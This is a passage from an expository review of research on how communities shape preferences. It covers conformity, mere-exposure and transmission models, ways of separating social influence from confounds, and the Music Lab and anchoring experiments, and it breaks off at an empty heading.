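Mauter and Liljeholm (2026), in *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, questioned whether agreement works as a reward at all. Their 359 participants gambled online in groups of three, and each could see what the other two chose and what both options paid. People were more likely to stay with an option that had just lost if the other two had also chosen it. Mauter and Liljeholm compared two explanations. In one, agreement is worth something, as if it were extra money. A player who values an option at V then updates that value by the rule

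V ← V + α($ + γc − V),

where $ is the payoff, c is the number of others who made the same choice, γ is how much agreement is worth to the player, and α is the speed of learning. In the other explanation, players learn only about money and separately tend to copy what they see others do.

The experimenters paired each kind of result with a background colour to tell the explanations apart. Players came to like the colours that appeared when they won money, as expected if money is a reward, but not the colours that appeared when everyone agreed. The copying explanation also predicted their choices better. This is good evidence that people can conform without finding agreement pleasant. But the other players were strangers who neither praised nor criticised anyone, so it is weaker evidence about the approval of a boss or a close friend.

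### How long the change lasts

In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), Huang, Kendrick and Yu repeated the face-rating task and varied the delay before the second rating. Chinese students rated 280 faces, saw a supposed average of 200 other students' ratings for each face, and returned to rate the faces again. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*, the group's ratings still had an effect after one day and after three days, but the researchers found no effect after seven days or three months. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* reports that children raised their ratings of faces that the group had rated higher, but did not lower their ratings of the others.

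The students' opinions probably did change, since few people would keep up an act for three days because of a number they saw once. But three days is very short compared with a lifelong taste for a regional dish. The difference may come from how little the students learned, since each number applied to one face and gave them no rule for judging others.

People sometimes generalize from a group's ratings of particular items to a whole category. In *Social Norms Shift Preferences for Healthy and Unhealthy Foods* (2016), some participants saw ratings suggesting that their peers preferred healthy food, and others saw the reverse. Three days later, the first group rated unhealthy foods at 3.95 on average and the second at 4.81. The gap also appeared for foods whose peer ratings they had not seen, so they had learned something about healthy and unhealthy food in general.

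The longest-lasting effect comes from an experiment on perception. In *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked people to sort patterns that varied gradually from radial, like the spokes of a wheel, to concentric, like ripples. Participants naturally put the boundary about halfway, at an angle of 46 degrees. For an hour and a half they then saw the answers of a supposed partner, whose boundary the experimenters had set at 60 degrees. Nobody told them which answers were correct. Their own boundary moved to 56 degrees, and when 17 of them returned six weeks later, the shift had persisted.

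Even people with days of earlier training on the correct boundary shifted by about 5.6 degrees. Participants also became more confident when they switched to their partner's answer than when they kept their own. The task did not involve liking anything, but it resembles how a trainee editor learns where "elegant" ends and "overwritten" begins, by seeing where a colleague draws the line hundreds of times. A community that corrects its members consistently may therefore produce much more durable standards than the face-rating experiments suggest.

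### Repeated exposure

A community can also change people's tastes without anyone judging or copying anyone, because it determines what they see, hear and eat every day. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc had people pronounce nonsense words that he described as Turkish, repeating some words up to 25 times. The people guessed whether each word meant something good or bad. The more often they had pronounced a word, the better they thought its meaning was. He found a similar pattern with invented Chinese characters and photographs of strangers.

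Exposure to something can make people like it even when they don't recognize it. In 1980 Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc flashed irregular eight-sided shapes on a screen for a thousandth of a second each. When people were later asked which of two shapes they had seen before, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. When they were asked which they liked better, 60% of the time they picked the one they had seen. Someone who acquires a preference this way cannot say where it came from, because she does not know she has seen the thing before.

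In a 1992 study, Moreland and Beach used four women of similar appearance. One never attended a university course, and the others attended it five, ten or fifteen times without talking to the students. At the end of term the students looked at photographs of all four. Few recognised any of the women, but they tended to prefer those who had come more often.

One common explanation for why people like familiar things is that the mind processes them more easily, and people mistake that ease for a feature of the thing itself. Zajonc preferred a simpler explanation, that people learn to feel safe with something they encounter repeatedly without harm. In both explanations, exposure changes how much people like something rather than what they believe about its quality, so a good review of something else should not undo the liking.

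The effect is modest and has limits. Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments in 1989 and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Liking often stops growing, or declines, as people become bored. Repetition can also make people dislike something more if they disliked it from the start. A further question is whether exposure increases liking for good and bad paintings equally.

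Exposure and approval are hard to separate outside the laboratory, because people in a town tend to approve of the things that surround them. A newcomer with no friends there would be a useful case. If he comes to like the local bread as much as his sociable neighbour does, familiarity is probably enough to produce the preference.

### From one generation to the next

The processes described so far explain how one person changes. Whether a community keeps its tastes for generations depends on whom children and newcomers learn from. If each copied one person at random, the share of the population with a given preference would stay about the same. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson considered learners with a conformist bias, who are disproportionately likely to adopt whatever most people around them do.

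Suppose that each learner observes three people. If two of the three prefer tea to coffee, a learner who copied one of them at random would become a tea drinker with probability 2/3. A conformist does so with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias. If only one of the three prefers tea, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. When all three agree, the learner copies them. If p is the share of tea drinkers in the present generation, adding up these cases gives the share in the next one:

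p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when tea drinkers are a majority and negative when they are a minority, so any majority tends to grow. With p = 0.6 and D = 0.3, the increase is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144. The share rises only from 60% to 61.4% in one generation, but it reaches 83% after ten and passes 90% after thirteen. A nearby town that began with 40% would move just as far in the other direction. Two communities with the same climate, income and information could therefore end up with opposite tastes that neither could give a reason for.

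A community can become uniform, however, without its members having a conformist bias. *Social learning may lead to population level conformity* (2017) discusses simulations by Franz and Matthews in which learners repeated whatever had rewarded them before. The more common of two behaviours ended up 8 percentage points ahead of the other when learners relied only on their own experience, and 96 points ahead when seeing a behaviour also made them more likely to try it. Someone may try tea because her friends drink it, and drink it again because she enjoyed it, without knowing or caring what the majority drinks.

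Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier, in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001), modeled parents who deliberately try to pass on their preferences, whereas nobody tries to pass anything on in conformist transmission. The parents make this effort because they want what is best for their children but judge it by their own preferences, which Bisin and Verdier call imperfect empathy. They succeed with probability d. Otherwise, the child adopts the preference of someone picked at random from the population. If a share q of the population has the parents' preference, their child will have it with probability d + (1 − d)q.

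Parents in a minority have more reason to try to pass on their preference, since a child who learns from the neighbours will probably not share it. Parents in a majority can rely largely on other people to pass theirs on. Suppose that a minority makes up 20% of the population, and that parents' probability of success is half the share of people who do not share their preference. That probability is 0.4 for minority parents and 0.1 for majority parents. Then 52% of the minority's children keep its preference, and 18% of the majority's children acquire it from other people. The minority therefore grows to 24.8% in the next generation. It continues to grow, and its parents gradually try less hard, until the two groups are equal in size and make equal effort.

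With D = 0.3, conformist transmission would have reduced the same minority from 20% to 17.1%. The two models make opposite predictions because they assume different things about what parents notice. Many parents know that they belong to a religious minority and choose schools and neighbourhoods accordingly, and Bisin and Verdier developed their approach partly to explain why such minorities had persisted in the United States. Few parents set out to protect a preference for sour yogurt or short sentences, so preferences that people cannot articulate are probably more susceptible to majority influence. Parents do pass on a good deal unintentionally, through what they cook or laugh at. If every group does this equally well, each group's share of the population stays the same.

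### The benefit of liking what others like

Sometimes an option is worth more because other people choose it. Suppose a new employee would enjoy watching cricket 2 points more than football if she watched alone. Her colleagues talk about sport at lunch, and being able to join in adds 5 points multiplied by the share of colleagues who follow the same sport. If that share is s for cricket and everyone else follows football, cricket is worth 2 + 5s to her and football is worth 5(1 − s). She will choose cricket only if s is above 0.3. In an office where a quarter of the staff follow cricket, she watches football, which lowers cricket's share and gives the next new employee who prefers cricket even less reason to choose it.

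Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this kind of conformity with cascades. A little new evidence can make a cascade collapse, but conformity that benefits those who conform becomes more robust the longer it goes on. Nobody in the office thinks football is the better game, so an article proving that cricket is better would not weaken their conformity. It might weaken considerably if half the staff left at once.

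At this point the employee has changed her behaviour but not her taste, though she may acquire the taste later. A season of matches will make football familiar, and she will build up what Stigler and Becker called consumption capital as she learns to follow the tactics. She also has a motive to come to like football, since pretending to enjoy it every week is tiring. If she never acquires the taste, she will stop watching when she changes jobs.

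Shared preferences matter more when they are moral. Ben-Ner and Putterman (1997), in *Values and Institutions in Economic Analysis*, argue that people inherit tendencies to cooperate and to care how others see them, and that their surroundings shape these into particular preferences. They treat values as preferences about how people behave, not only about what they end up with. Traders who refuse to cheat because they think it wrong need fewer inspectors, contracts and prisons, so everyone may be better off if a society can bring people up to feel that way. This gives a group good reason to want its members to internalise its norms. But any one trader could profit from the honesty of the others without internalising the norms himself, so the explanation for why he does has to come from upbringing, correction and habit.

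People can also value a choice less because others share it. In 1950 the economist Harvey Leibenstein described snobs, who want less of a product as more people buy it. A snob's preferences are as social as a conformist's, because both depend on what other people buy.

The table gives the predictions for each process on its own. The experiments above mostly did not test the predictions about leaving the group, as few of them followed anyone for more than a few days.

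| Process | Could the person report it? | Should the preference outlast leaving the group? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from others' choices | Often, though she may not realise that the others were copying too | Until she meets better evidence, which may include what her new neighbours choose |
| Approval and correction | Partly. She may remember praise or mockery but underestimate how far she gave way, as Asch's subjects did | Not if she was only complying. A standard she learned through long and consistent correction should last |
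| Repeated exposure | Rarely, since liking can grow for things she does not remember meeting | Yes, but it may fade as other things become familiar |
| Transmission from parents and peers | Often for a religion or a language, seldom for habits that nobody discussed | Usually, especially if she learned it early and did not depend on the group's approval |
| Benefit of liking what others like | Usually, if she is willing to admit it | No, unless she has come to enjoy the thing for itself |

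## How researchers separate social influence from other causes

If the editors at a magazine all reject the same sentences, they may have learned to do so from each other. But the magazine may also hire only people who already avoid such sentences, or its readers may cancel their subscriptions whenever the prose gets too long. The cause matters to anyone who wants to change the magazine, because persuading one editor will also persuade some of the others if the editors influence one another, but not otherwise.

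The economist Charles Manski calls this the reflection problem. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both, no matter how many people they watched in front of mirrors.

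### What observation alone can show

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, put the problem into an equation. Suppose that y is what someone spends on coffee in a month, m is the average in her town, and z is her income in thousands of dollars. Leaving out unrelated causes,

y = βm + γz,

where β is how strongly people respond to what others spend and γ is how strongly they respond to their own income. If everyone in a town has the same income, then m = βm + γz, so m = γz/(1 − β). With no social influence (β = 0) and γ = $10, a town's average spending rises by $10 for every extra $1,000 of income. With strong influence (β = 0.5) and γ = $5, it also rises by $10. Data from a thousand such towns could not tell the two apart.

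Where incomes vary within a town, a researcher can compare neighbours. Someone who earns $1,000 more than a neighbour spends $10 more if there is no social influence and $5 more if there is some. But this works only if the town's average income affects people solely through the town's average spending. Rich towns may have better cafés, or people may want to look as prosperous as their neighbours, whatever the neighbours drink. Either would widen the spending gap between rich and poor towns, just as imitation does.

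Researchers also have to know whose behaviour people respond to, and Manski proved that they cannot infer this from data on behaviour. Records of what people do in Milan would have been little help in explaining the Pakistani father's behaviour, because his reference network was in his home village. Manski thought such gaps in the evidence allowed many economists to keep regarding social effects as spurious while sociologists regarded them as fundamental.

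Data on who is friends with whom are not enough to separate social influence from other causes. In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) asked why Ian might jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example might inspire him, or the bridge might be collapsing. The hardest case is when the two became friends through a love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that no researcher recorded. Joey's jump is evidence that he likes thrills, and their friendship makes it more likely that Ian does too. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's future behaviour even if neither influences the other.

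Researchers have tried to remove the effect of homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, by comparing people who are alike in every recorded respect. In 2009 Aral and colleagues did this with 46 characteristics of instant-messaging users, to estimate how much of an online service's spread was due to friends influencing each other. Shalizi and Thomas replied that any unrecorded characteristic that affected both friendship and adoption would still look like influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and whose weights then change because of the injuries, which few data sets would include.

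Christakis and Fowler used another test, based on one-sided friendships, in a study of obesity. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared cause such as a new fast-food restaurant should affect both alike. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which nobody influenced anybody and still found this asymmetry. It can arise when people named as friends differ systematically from the people who name them.

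Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a preference to a shared trait when it spread through social influence. Suppose a fashion for sour beer happens to start among a few engineers and spreads to their friends, who are mostly engineers too. A survey will then show that engineers like sour beer, and researchers could easily conclude that something about engineers suits them to it, when they have only copied each other.

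*Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables* (2025) takes a more promising approach. An instrumental variable changes one friend's behaviour and can affect the other friend's behaviour only through that change. A coupon that a shop sends to Joey but not to Ian would qualify if the shop chose its recipients by lottery and Joey could not pass the coupon on. Manski thought earlier methods of this kind replaced one suspect assumption with others that were "no less suspect". That seems too harsh when there really was a lottery, but most data come from settings without one, so many researchers run the lottery themselves.

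### Parallel groups

Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagine trying to persuade a fan of the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected, that its later success was partly luck. The fan can always reply that the book was what people wanted. To settle the argument, one would have to rerun history several times from the day of publication. If the book succeeded every time, it would owe its success to its own qualities.

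The Music Lab experiments separated social influence from other causes on a small scale, with 48 songs by unknown bands. A website randomly assigned visitors to separate "worlds" that offered the same songs and started out the same. In most worlds, visitors saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Visitors in an independent group saw no counts. Because assignment was random, the worlds did not attract different kinds of people. If a song had 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, either early choices had influenced later ones or the difference was chance. To find out how much difference chance alone would produce, Salganik and Watts randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves each time. The worlds with counts differed from each other more than the halves did.

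This design needs many people because each world of several hundred visitors produces only one outcome. Three experiments used 17,271 people, yet the third had enough for only two worlds with counts. The design also does not separate informational influence from a wish to share other people's tastes.

It also misses any influence that reached everyone before the experiment began. Visitors in the independent group had spent years listening to music with friends and family. When Salganik and Watts recruited an older and more international independent group, the songs' popularity correlated only 0.37 with their popularity in the earlier group, which was mostly American teenagers. Neither group saw the website's download counts, so the counts cannot have caused that difference. The independent group shows what people choose without knowing the latest downloads, but not what they would choose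 if they had grown up alone.

Counts may also affect people in ways unrelated to which option is popular. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, repeated the design with 1,000 AI agents, all running on the same model, and had them choose economics papers to read from a list of 114. Agents that saw earlier agents' choices picked 14.3 papers on average, and agents that did not picked 17.3. Chupilkin suggests the display may have implied a norm of being selective. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by showing everyone counts and varying only the numbers. In a second experiment, with communities of ten agents, Chupilkin gave randomly chosen papers five invented selections at the start. Agents then chose those papers 60% of the time and the others 14%.

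### A single planted vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), tested social influence on people who did not know they were in an experiment. On a news site where readers vote comments up or down, they randomly gave new comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments. Random assignment was essential because a comment with a high score may be a good comment that later readers would have liked anyway.

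According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with a planted up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. Such comments were 30% more likely to reach a very high score, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Planted down-votes led to more down-votes, but they led to even more up-votes from readers who seemed to be correcting them, and had no lasting effect overall. The planted up-votes had an effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

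A planted vote could raise a comment's score by changing readers' opinions or by drawing in readers who were already inclined to vote up. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, recalls that the journal's reviewers pressed the team hard on this. The same users appeared many times in the data, so the researchers could check who voted. The planted votes led more people to vote, but the researchers found little sign that these votes attracted a different type of voter. Within groups of similar users, the share of up-votes changed, so changed opinions accounted for at least part of the effect. The experiment measured opinions only by how people voted, and it could not show whether anybody still liked the comment a week later.

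Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, got different results on Reddit. A planted up-vote raised the final scores of posts by 11% but made no significant difference to those of comments. A planted down-vote lowered the scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, with no sign that readers were correcting it. One likely reason is that Reddit shows high-scoring items first, whereas the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time. On Reddit a down-vote also pushes a comment down the page, where fewer people see it and can up-vote it. The experiment therefore measured the effects of persuasion and visibility together. Asking Reddit's users would not have helped much to separate the two, because in a survey that Glenski and Weninger cite, users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted.

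Votes and clicks can even move in the opposite direction from private opinion. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, showed about a million Facebook users posts for a racial justice organisation and randomly varied the comments underneath. Compared with no comments, hostile comments increased clicks on the organisation's link by 15% and reactions, comments and shares by 43%. Supportive comments had little effect. In a separate survey experiment, however, similar hostile comments made people's attitudes less favourable to the cause and reduced donations by 7.2%.

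### People who move

No experimenter can give someone a new community for ten years, but people do this to themselves when they move. A movers design compares their behaviour before and after the move with what is usual in each place. Its basic equation is

behaviour after the move = (1 − θ) × origin + θ × destination.

Suppose doctors in one region order a scan for 40% of patients with a certain complaint, and doctors in another order one for 60%. A typical doctor moves from the first region to the second and then orders scans for 52%. Her rate has moved 12 points across the 20-point gap, so θ, the share of the gap covered, is 0.6. One doctor might have changed for various reasons, so researchers estimate θ from many movers.

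Comparing the same people before and after a move removes the effect of their permanent traits, such as a cautious temperament. But people may also choose places that suit them, so researchers check whether those who later move to different places behave alike beforehand. Molitor (2016), in *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles*, found that cardiologists did, and that in the first year after moving, their practice shifted by 60% to 80% of the difference between their old and new regions. This check makes self-selection a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out that some doctors moved because their views had just begun to change.

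The greater difficulty is that θ includes more than norms. A doctor who moves gets new colleagues, who may disapprove of her decisions, but she may also get a hospital with more scanners, different fees, and patients who are quicker to sue. θ includes the effects of all these differences. A doctor who neither knew nor cared what her colleagues did would still order more scans where scanners were plentiful. To isolate norms, a researcher needs a choice for which prices, equipment and incentives are similar in both places. Prescribing comes closer to this than surgery, since it requires no machine. *What Causes Geographic Variation in Drug Prescribing?* (Beheshti and Neller, 2023) found that doctors who moved adapted only partly, and attributed 60% to 70% of the variation in drug spending to the doctors themselves. Equipment may explain why the cardiologists changed more, but prescribing differs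 from cardiac treatment in many other ways.

We also can't treat 1 − θ as the part of a preference that owes nothing to a community. People stop complying with local norms when they leave, which raises θ, but they keep the tastes they have internalised, which lowers it. We should therefore expect a low θ both if communities shape people deeply and if they do not shape them at all. Comparing people who left at different ages helps distinguish these cases, since someone who left at five had less time to learn the local taste than someone who left at twenty-five.

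The speed of the change also helps separate the causes. Prices, rules and equipment differ from the first day, so most of their effect should come quickly. Suppose movers cover 60% of the gap in the first year and 80% after ten years. The additional 20 points must have a slower cause, such as growing familiarity or repeated correction. That cause need not be social, because a doctor may take years to master a procedure, and a household may keep its old coffee machine until it breaks. The quick change may be partly social, since people can start complying with a new group within days. Molitor found no further change after the first year, so a gradual change of taste is an unlikely explanation for the cardiologists' behavior.

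### Twins

Some of the preferences people keep when they move may be genetic. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If identical twins agree more about music than fraternal twins do, genes probably influence musical taste.

The standard twin model divides the variation in a preference into three shares. A is the share due to genes. C is the share due to the shared environment, or whatever makes children raised together more alike. E is the share due to the unique environment, which includes everything else, even measurement error. The correlation between identical twins should be A + C, and the correlation between fraternal twins should be A/2 + C. If these correlations are 0.6 and 0.4, A is twice the difference, or 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for C and 0.4 for E.

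These shares do not separate social from non-social causes. A parent's influence on both twins counts towards C, but the influence of a friend whom only one twin knows counts towards E. If an inherited sense of rhythm leads both twins to join bands, and their bandmates then change what they like, that change counts towards the genetic share. The model also assumes that identical twins do not grow up in more similar surroundings than fraternal twins. If parents and friends treat identical twins more alike, and this affects the preference, the model will overstate the genetic share.

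Even if all its assumptions hold, the model explains only why people in the sample differ from one another. Suppose that everyone in a country grows up eating sour yogurt, and that this raises everyone's liking for it by three points on a ten-point scale. The differences between people stay the same, and so do the correlations between twins and the values of A, C and E. A researcher could find that the shared environment accounts for none of the variation, although the country's habits are the main reason its people like sour yogurt. In an extreme case, such as a sample of twins who all have Finnish as a first language, there is no variation to divide up, even though they all learned the language from the people around them. To detect an influence of this kind, researchers have to compare people from different communities.

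### Guessing what others will say

None of these designs shows what a community's norm is, and members of the community may be unable to state it. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) instead paid people to guess how others would judge an action.

The 199 participants read about someone deciding how to divide $10 with a stranger. They rated each possible choice as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. Afterward, the experimenter picked one choice at random and paid an extra $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in the session. A participant who privately thought selfishness was fine would therefore have the best chance of earning the bonus if she gave the rating she expected from the others.

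Krupka and Weber told one group of participants that the decider started with all $10 and could give some to a stranger. They told another group that both people started with $5 and the decider could give or take. Both versions allowed the same final divisions, including one that left the decider with $8 and the stranger with $2. When the decider reached that division by giving $2, 35% of participants called it very inappropriate, 51% somewhat inappropriate, 10% somewhat appropriate and 4% very appropriate. Krupka and Weber scored these answers −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, for an average of −0.44. When the decider reached the same division by taking $3, the average was −0.67, and the most common answer changed from "somewhat" to "very" inappropriate. Participants could give these ratings without explaining why taking is worse, or having thought about it before.

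Krupka and Weber then used the ratings to predict behaviour, assuming that people care about money and about how appropriate an action is. Suppose someone values each point on the appropriateness scale at $2.80. In the giving version, keeping all $10 has a rating of −0.80, so it is worth 10 − 2.24 = $7.76 to her. An equal split has a rating of 0.87 and is worth 5 + 2.44 = $7.44, so she keeps everything. In the taking version, the ratings are −0.90 and 0.93. Taking everything is now worth $7.48 and an equal split $7.60, so she splits the money equally. Her choice changes only because the ratings do, since her values and the sums on offer are the same in both versions. Krupka and Weber found that the ratings and the money together predicted how a separate set of participants changed their choices from one version to another.

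The method depends on people using a norm to coordinate, but they might use something else. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because participants could have matched each other by choosing the middle. Self-interest seems to be less of a problem. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that ratings were similar whether they came from deciders, recipients or people with no stake in the outcome.

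The answers may also depend on whose answers people are trying to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked American and foreign-born participants about tipping and punctuality, and varied whether they had to match someone from their university in general or someone with a particular birthplace. The method is therefore useful for studying people who belong to more than one community, but a researcher has to decide which community to ask about.

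A publisher could play the same game with the magazine's editors, paying them to match each other's ratings of fifty sentences. If they matched each other far more often than editors from other magazines could match them, they would have a house standard, even if none of them could state it. But the publisher still wouldn't know whether they liked that standard, because every editor might privately enjoy long sentences and correctly expect the others to rate them low.

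## Markets: popularity, prices and brands

A company's sales depend partly on what its customers like, but also on what they believe about the product, often because other people have bought it, and on what local shops stock and charge. Any of these can keep a product in the lead for years. Free samples might end a lead that is due to a mistaken belief, but not one that is due to a settled taste or to shops that stock little else.

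### Forty-eight unknown songs

The Music Lab experiments tested how much popularity by itself affects people's choices. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts offered free songs to 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. They left out any band that had toured widely, and two music experts recognised none of the 48 that remained. They also asked participants about three other bands from the same pool, and participants recognised two of these no more often than "Peter on Fire", a band the researchers had invented.

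Each participant picked a song from a menu, rated it from one to five stars while it played, and then decided whether to download it. In each of two experiments, about 1,400 people were in an independent group that did not see download counts, and about 700 were in each of eight worlds that did. The first experiment showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The second showed them in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song came first.

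Visitors used the counts to choose songs. In the first experiment, they had about a 20% chance of playing whichever song was most popular at the time and a 7% chance of playing a song of average popularity. Salganik and Watts report that these chances were almost 50% and about 5% in the second experiment.

The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two songs picked at random, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets every download. In the first experiment it was 0.24 without download counts and between 0.28 and 0.42 in the eight worlds with them. In the second it was 0.19 without counts and between 0.45 and 0.56 with them. With 48 songs, the average share is 2.1%, so two songs differ by 2.1 percentage points on average when the coefficient is 0.5 and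 by 0.8 points when it is 0.19.

It also became harder to predict which songs would succeed. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reports that a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 1.3 in the second. Random halves of the independent groups differed by only 0.4 or 0.5 points. Songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly elsewhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

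Good market research would have helped a record company only a little. Predicting a song's share in one of the eight worlds from its exact popularity in the second experiment's independent group would have given an error 16% smaller than guessing that every song would do equally well. Results from another market would have been almost no help. A third experiment had an older and more international audience, and using that audience's results to predict the younger audience's reduced the error by 2%. For example, the acoustic ballad "Life's Mystery" came fifth in one of the older audience's worlds and sixth in the other, but it had finished in the bottom half in six of the younger audience's eight worlds.

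Salganik and Watts compare this result to an informational cascade. The counts helped each visitor find songs worth trying, but because visitors were influenced by them, the final counts were a less accurate measure of which songs people would have chosen on their own.

### Whether popularity changed tastes

Participants had to play a song before they could download it, so the counts may only have affected which songs they tried. All of this could have happened even if nobody liked a song more because it was popular.

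Krumme and colleagues concluded that this happened. They simulated the experiments as a series of two-step decisions. The chance that someone played a song depended on its title, its place on the screen and its download count. The chance that the person then downloaded it was fixed for each song, at the rate in the independent group. The simulated markets resembled the real ones. In the second experiment, the average Gini coefficient was 0.52 in the simulation and 0.51 in reality, but in the first the figures were 0.40 and 0.35.

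Popularity may still have affected the second step, despite the reasonable fit. In the second experiment, people who saw counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, compared with 38% in the independent group. In the older audience, the figures were 19% and 14%. People who saw counts also gave slightly higher ratings. Perhaps popularity made songs sound better, but the counts also led people to better songs, which would raise the averages without changing anyone's opinion. Comparing ratings of the same song when its count was high and when it was low would be a better test.

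In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed people false download counts. After real downloads had accumulated, they inverted the ranking in two new worlds, so that the most popular song swapped places and counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. Many songs given a false lead went on to attract more real downloads than they otherwise would have. But the very best songs recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. That drop suggests that false popularity did not make people like the songs.

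Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, used the same data but emphasised the recovery. He examined the 20 swapped pairs in which the better song had lost its place, judging by the choices of people who saw no counts. In every pair, the worse song's false lead shrank. In the second half of the experiment, the song that had fallen from first place to last got more downloads than the song that had replaced it, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

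His explanation is that a bad choice can keep its lead only if people choose it at least as often as those before them did. Suppose that 15% of people would choose option A if left alone, but that 95% of the first visitors happen to choose it. If later visitors give equal weight to their own taste and to A's popularity, 55% of them will choose A, halfway between 15% and 95%. Once these later visitors are as numerous as the first, A's overall share is down to 75%, and only 45% of the next visitors will choose it. The share keeps falling towards 15%, and would still do so, though more slowly, if people gave their own taste a weight of only a tenth.

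In practice, people give their own judgement considerable weight. In one experiment on informational cascades, participants earned money for guessing which of two urns a ball came from. When about 90% of earlier participants had guessed wrong, only 77% of later ones followed them, although under the cascade model nearly all should have done so. In a wine tasting, people saw ratings, attributed to four earlier tasters, that favoured one of two wines. When the wines were identical, about two-thirds of people agreed with the ratings, counting ties as half. But when the experimenters had spoiled the favoured wine with vinegar, only 17% agreed.

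Van de Rijt also ran an experiment long enough to see where such a process ends. Online, 5,068 people chose between pairs of wallpapers, pieces of music, modern artworks and other things. When people couldn't see how many others had chosen each option, 31% to 41% chose the less popular one in each of the seven pairs. When they could, the counts started with false numbers that gave the less popular option 93% of earlier choices. About half of the first hundred people chose that option, but by the end the more popular one led in all seven pairs.

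The result changed when popularity controlled what people could choose. In another version, each participant saw only the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same option, the computer recorded it as the participant's choice. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven pairs. Van de Rijt argues that inferior products are more likely to stay on top because buyers seldom come across the alternatives than because they cannot resist a crowd.

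This is good evidence about download counts and similar signals from strangers. The experiments did not include teasing from friends or the fondness that may come from hearing a song for years. The recovery was also in the songs' order, not in the size of their leads. A slightly better song can still end up with far more downloads than it would have had without the counts.

### Arbitrary prices

An arbitrary price can affect how much people will pay for a product. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed MIT business students six products, including wine, Belgian chocolates and computer accessories. Students first said whether they would buy each item at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then named the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard,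 while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

Yet the students' offers were consistent. Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and his colleagues concluded that people know roughly how much more one thing is worth than another, but have little idea what either is worth in dollars. The first price they consider gives them a dollar figure to start from, and they keep their later valuations in line with it. An economist who saw only the later valuations might think they came from a settled preference.

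If this were generally true, a town's residents could share a sense of what coffee should cost merely because they had all first seen it at the same price. But later experiments have given mixed and mostly weaker results. Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability*, found the effect among Swedish students, though it was smaller among those who scored higher on a cognitive ability test. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries.

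Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) asked a large sample of people whether they would sell a bottle of wine at an obviously random price. *On the Effect of Anchoring on Valuations When the Anchor Is Transparently Uninformative* reports that this price made no difference to how much they valued the wine. After the participants traded with each other, the members of each trading group agreed more closely about what the wine was worth, so other people's bids and offers affected their valuations.

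Prices outside the laboratory are seldom random. Salganik and Watts mention a study in which false listing prices influenced estate agents' valuations of houses. The agents' mistake was understandable, since a listing price normally reflects somebody's knowledge of the house. Salganik and Watts also warn against predicting a market's behaviour from an individual's. If bidders simply anchored on the first number they saw, a higher starting price would produce a higher final price. But in real auctions, a lower starting price can lead to a higher final price by attracting more bidders, who then compete with each other.

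### Trade and fairness

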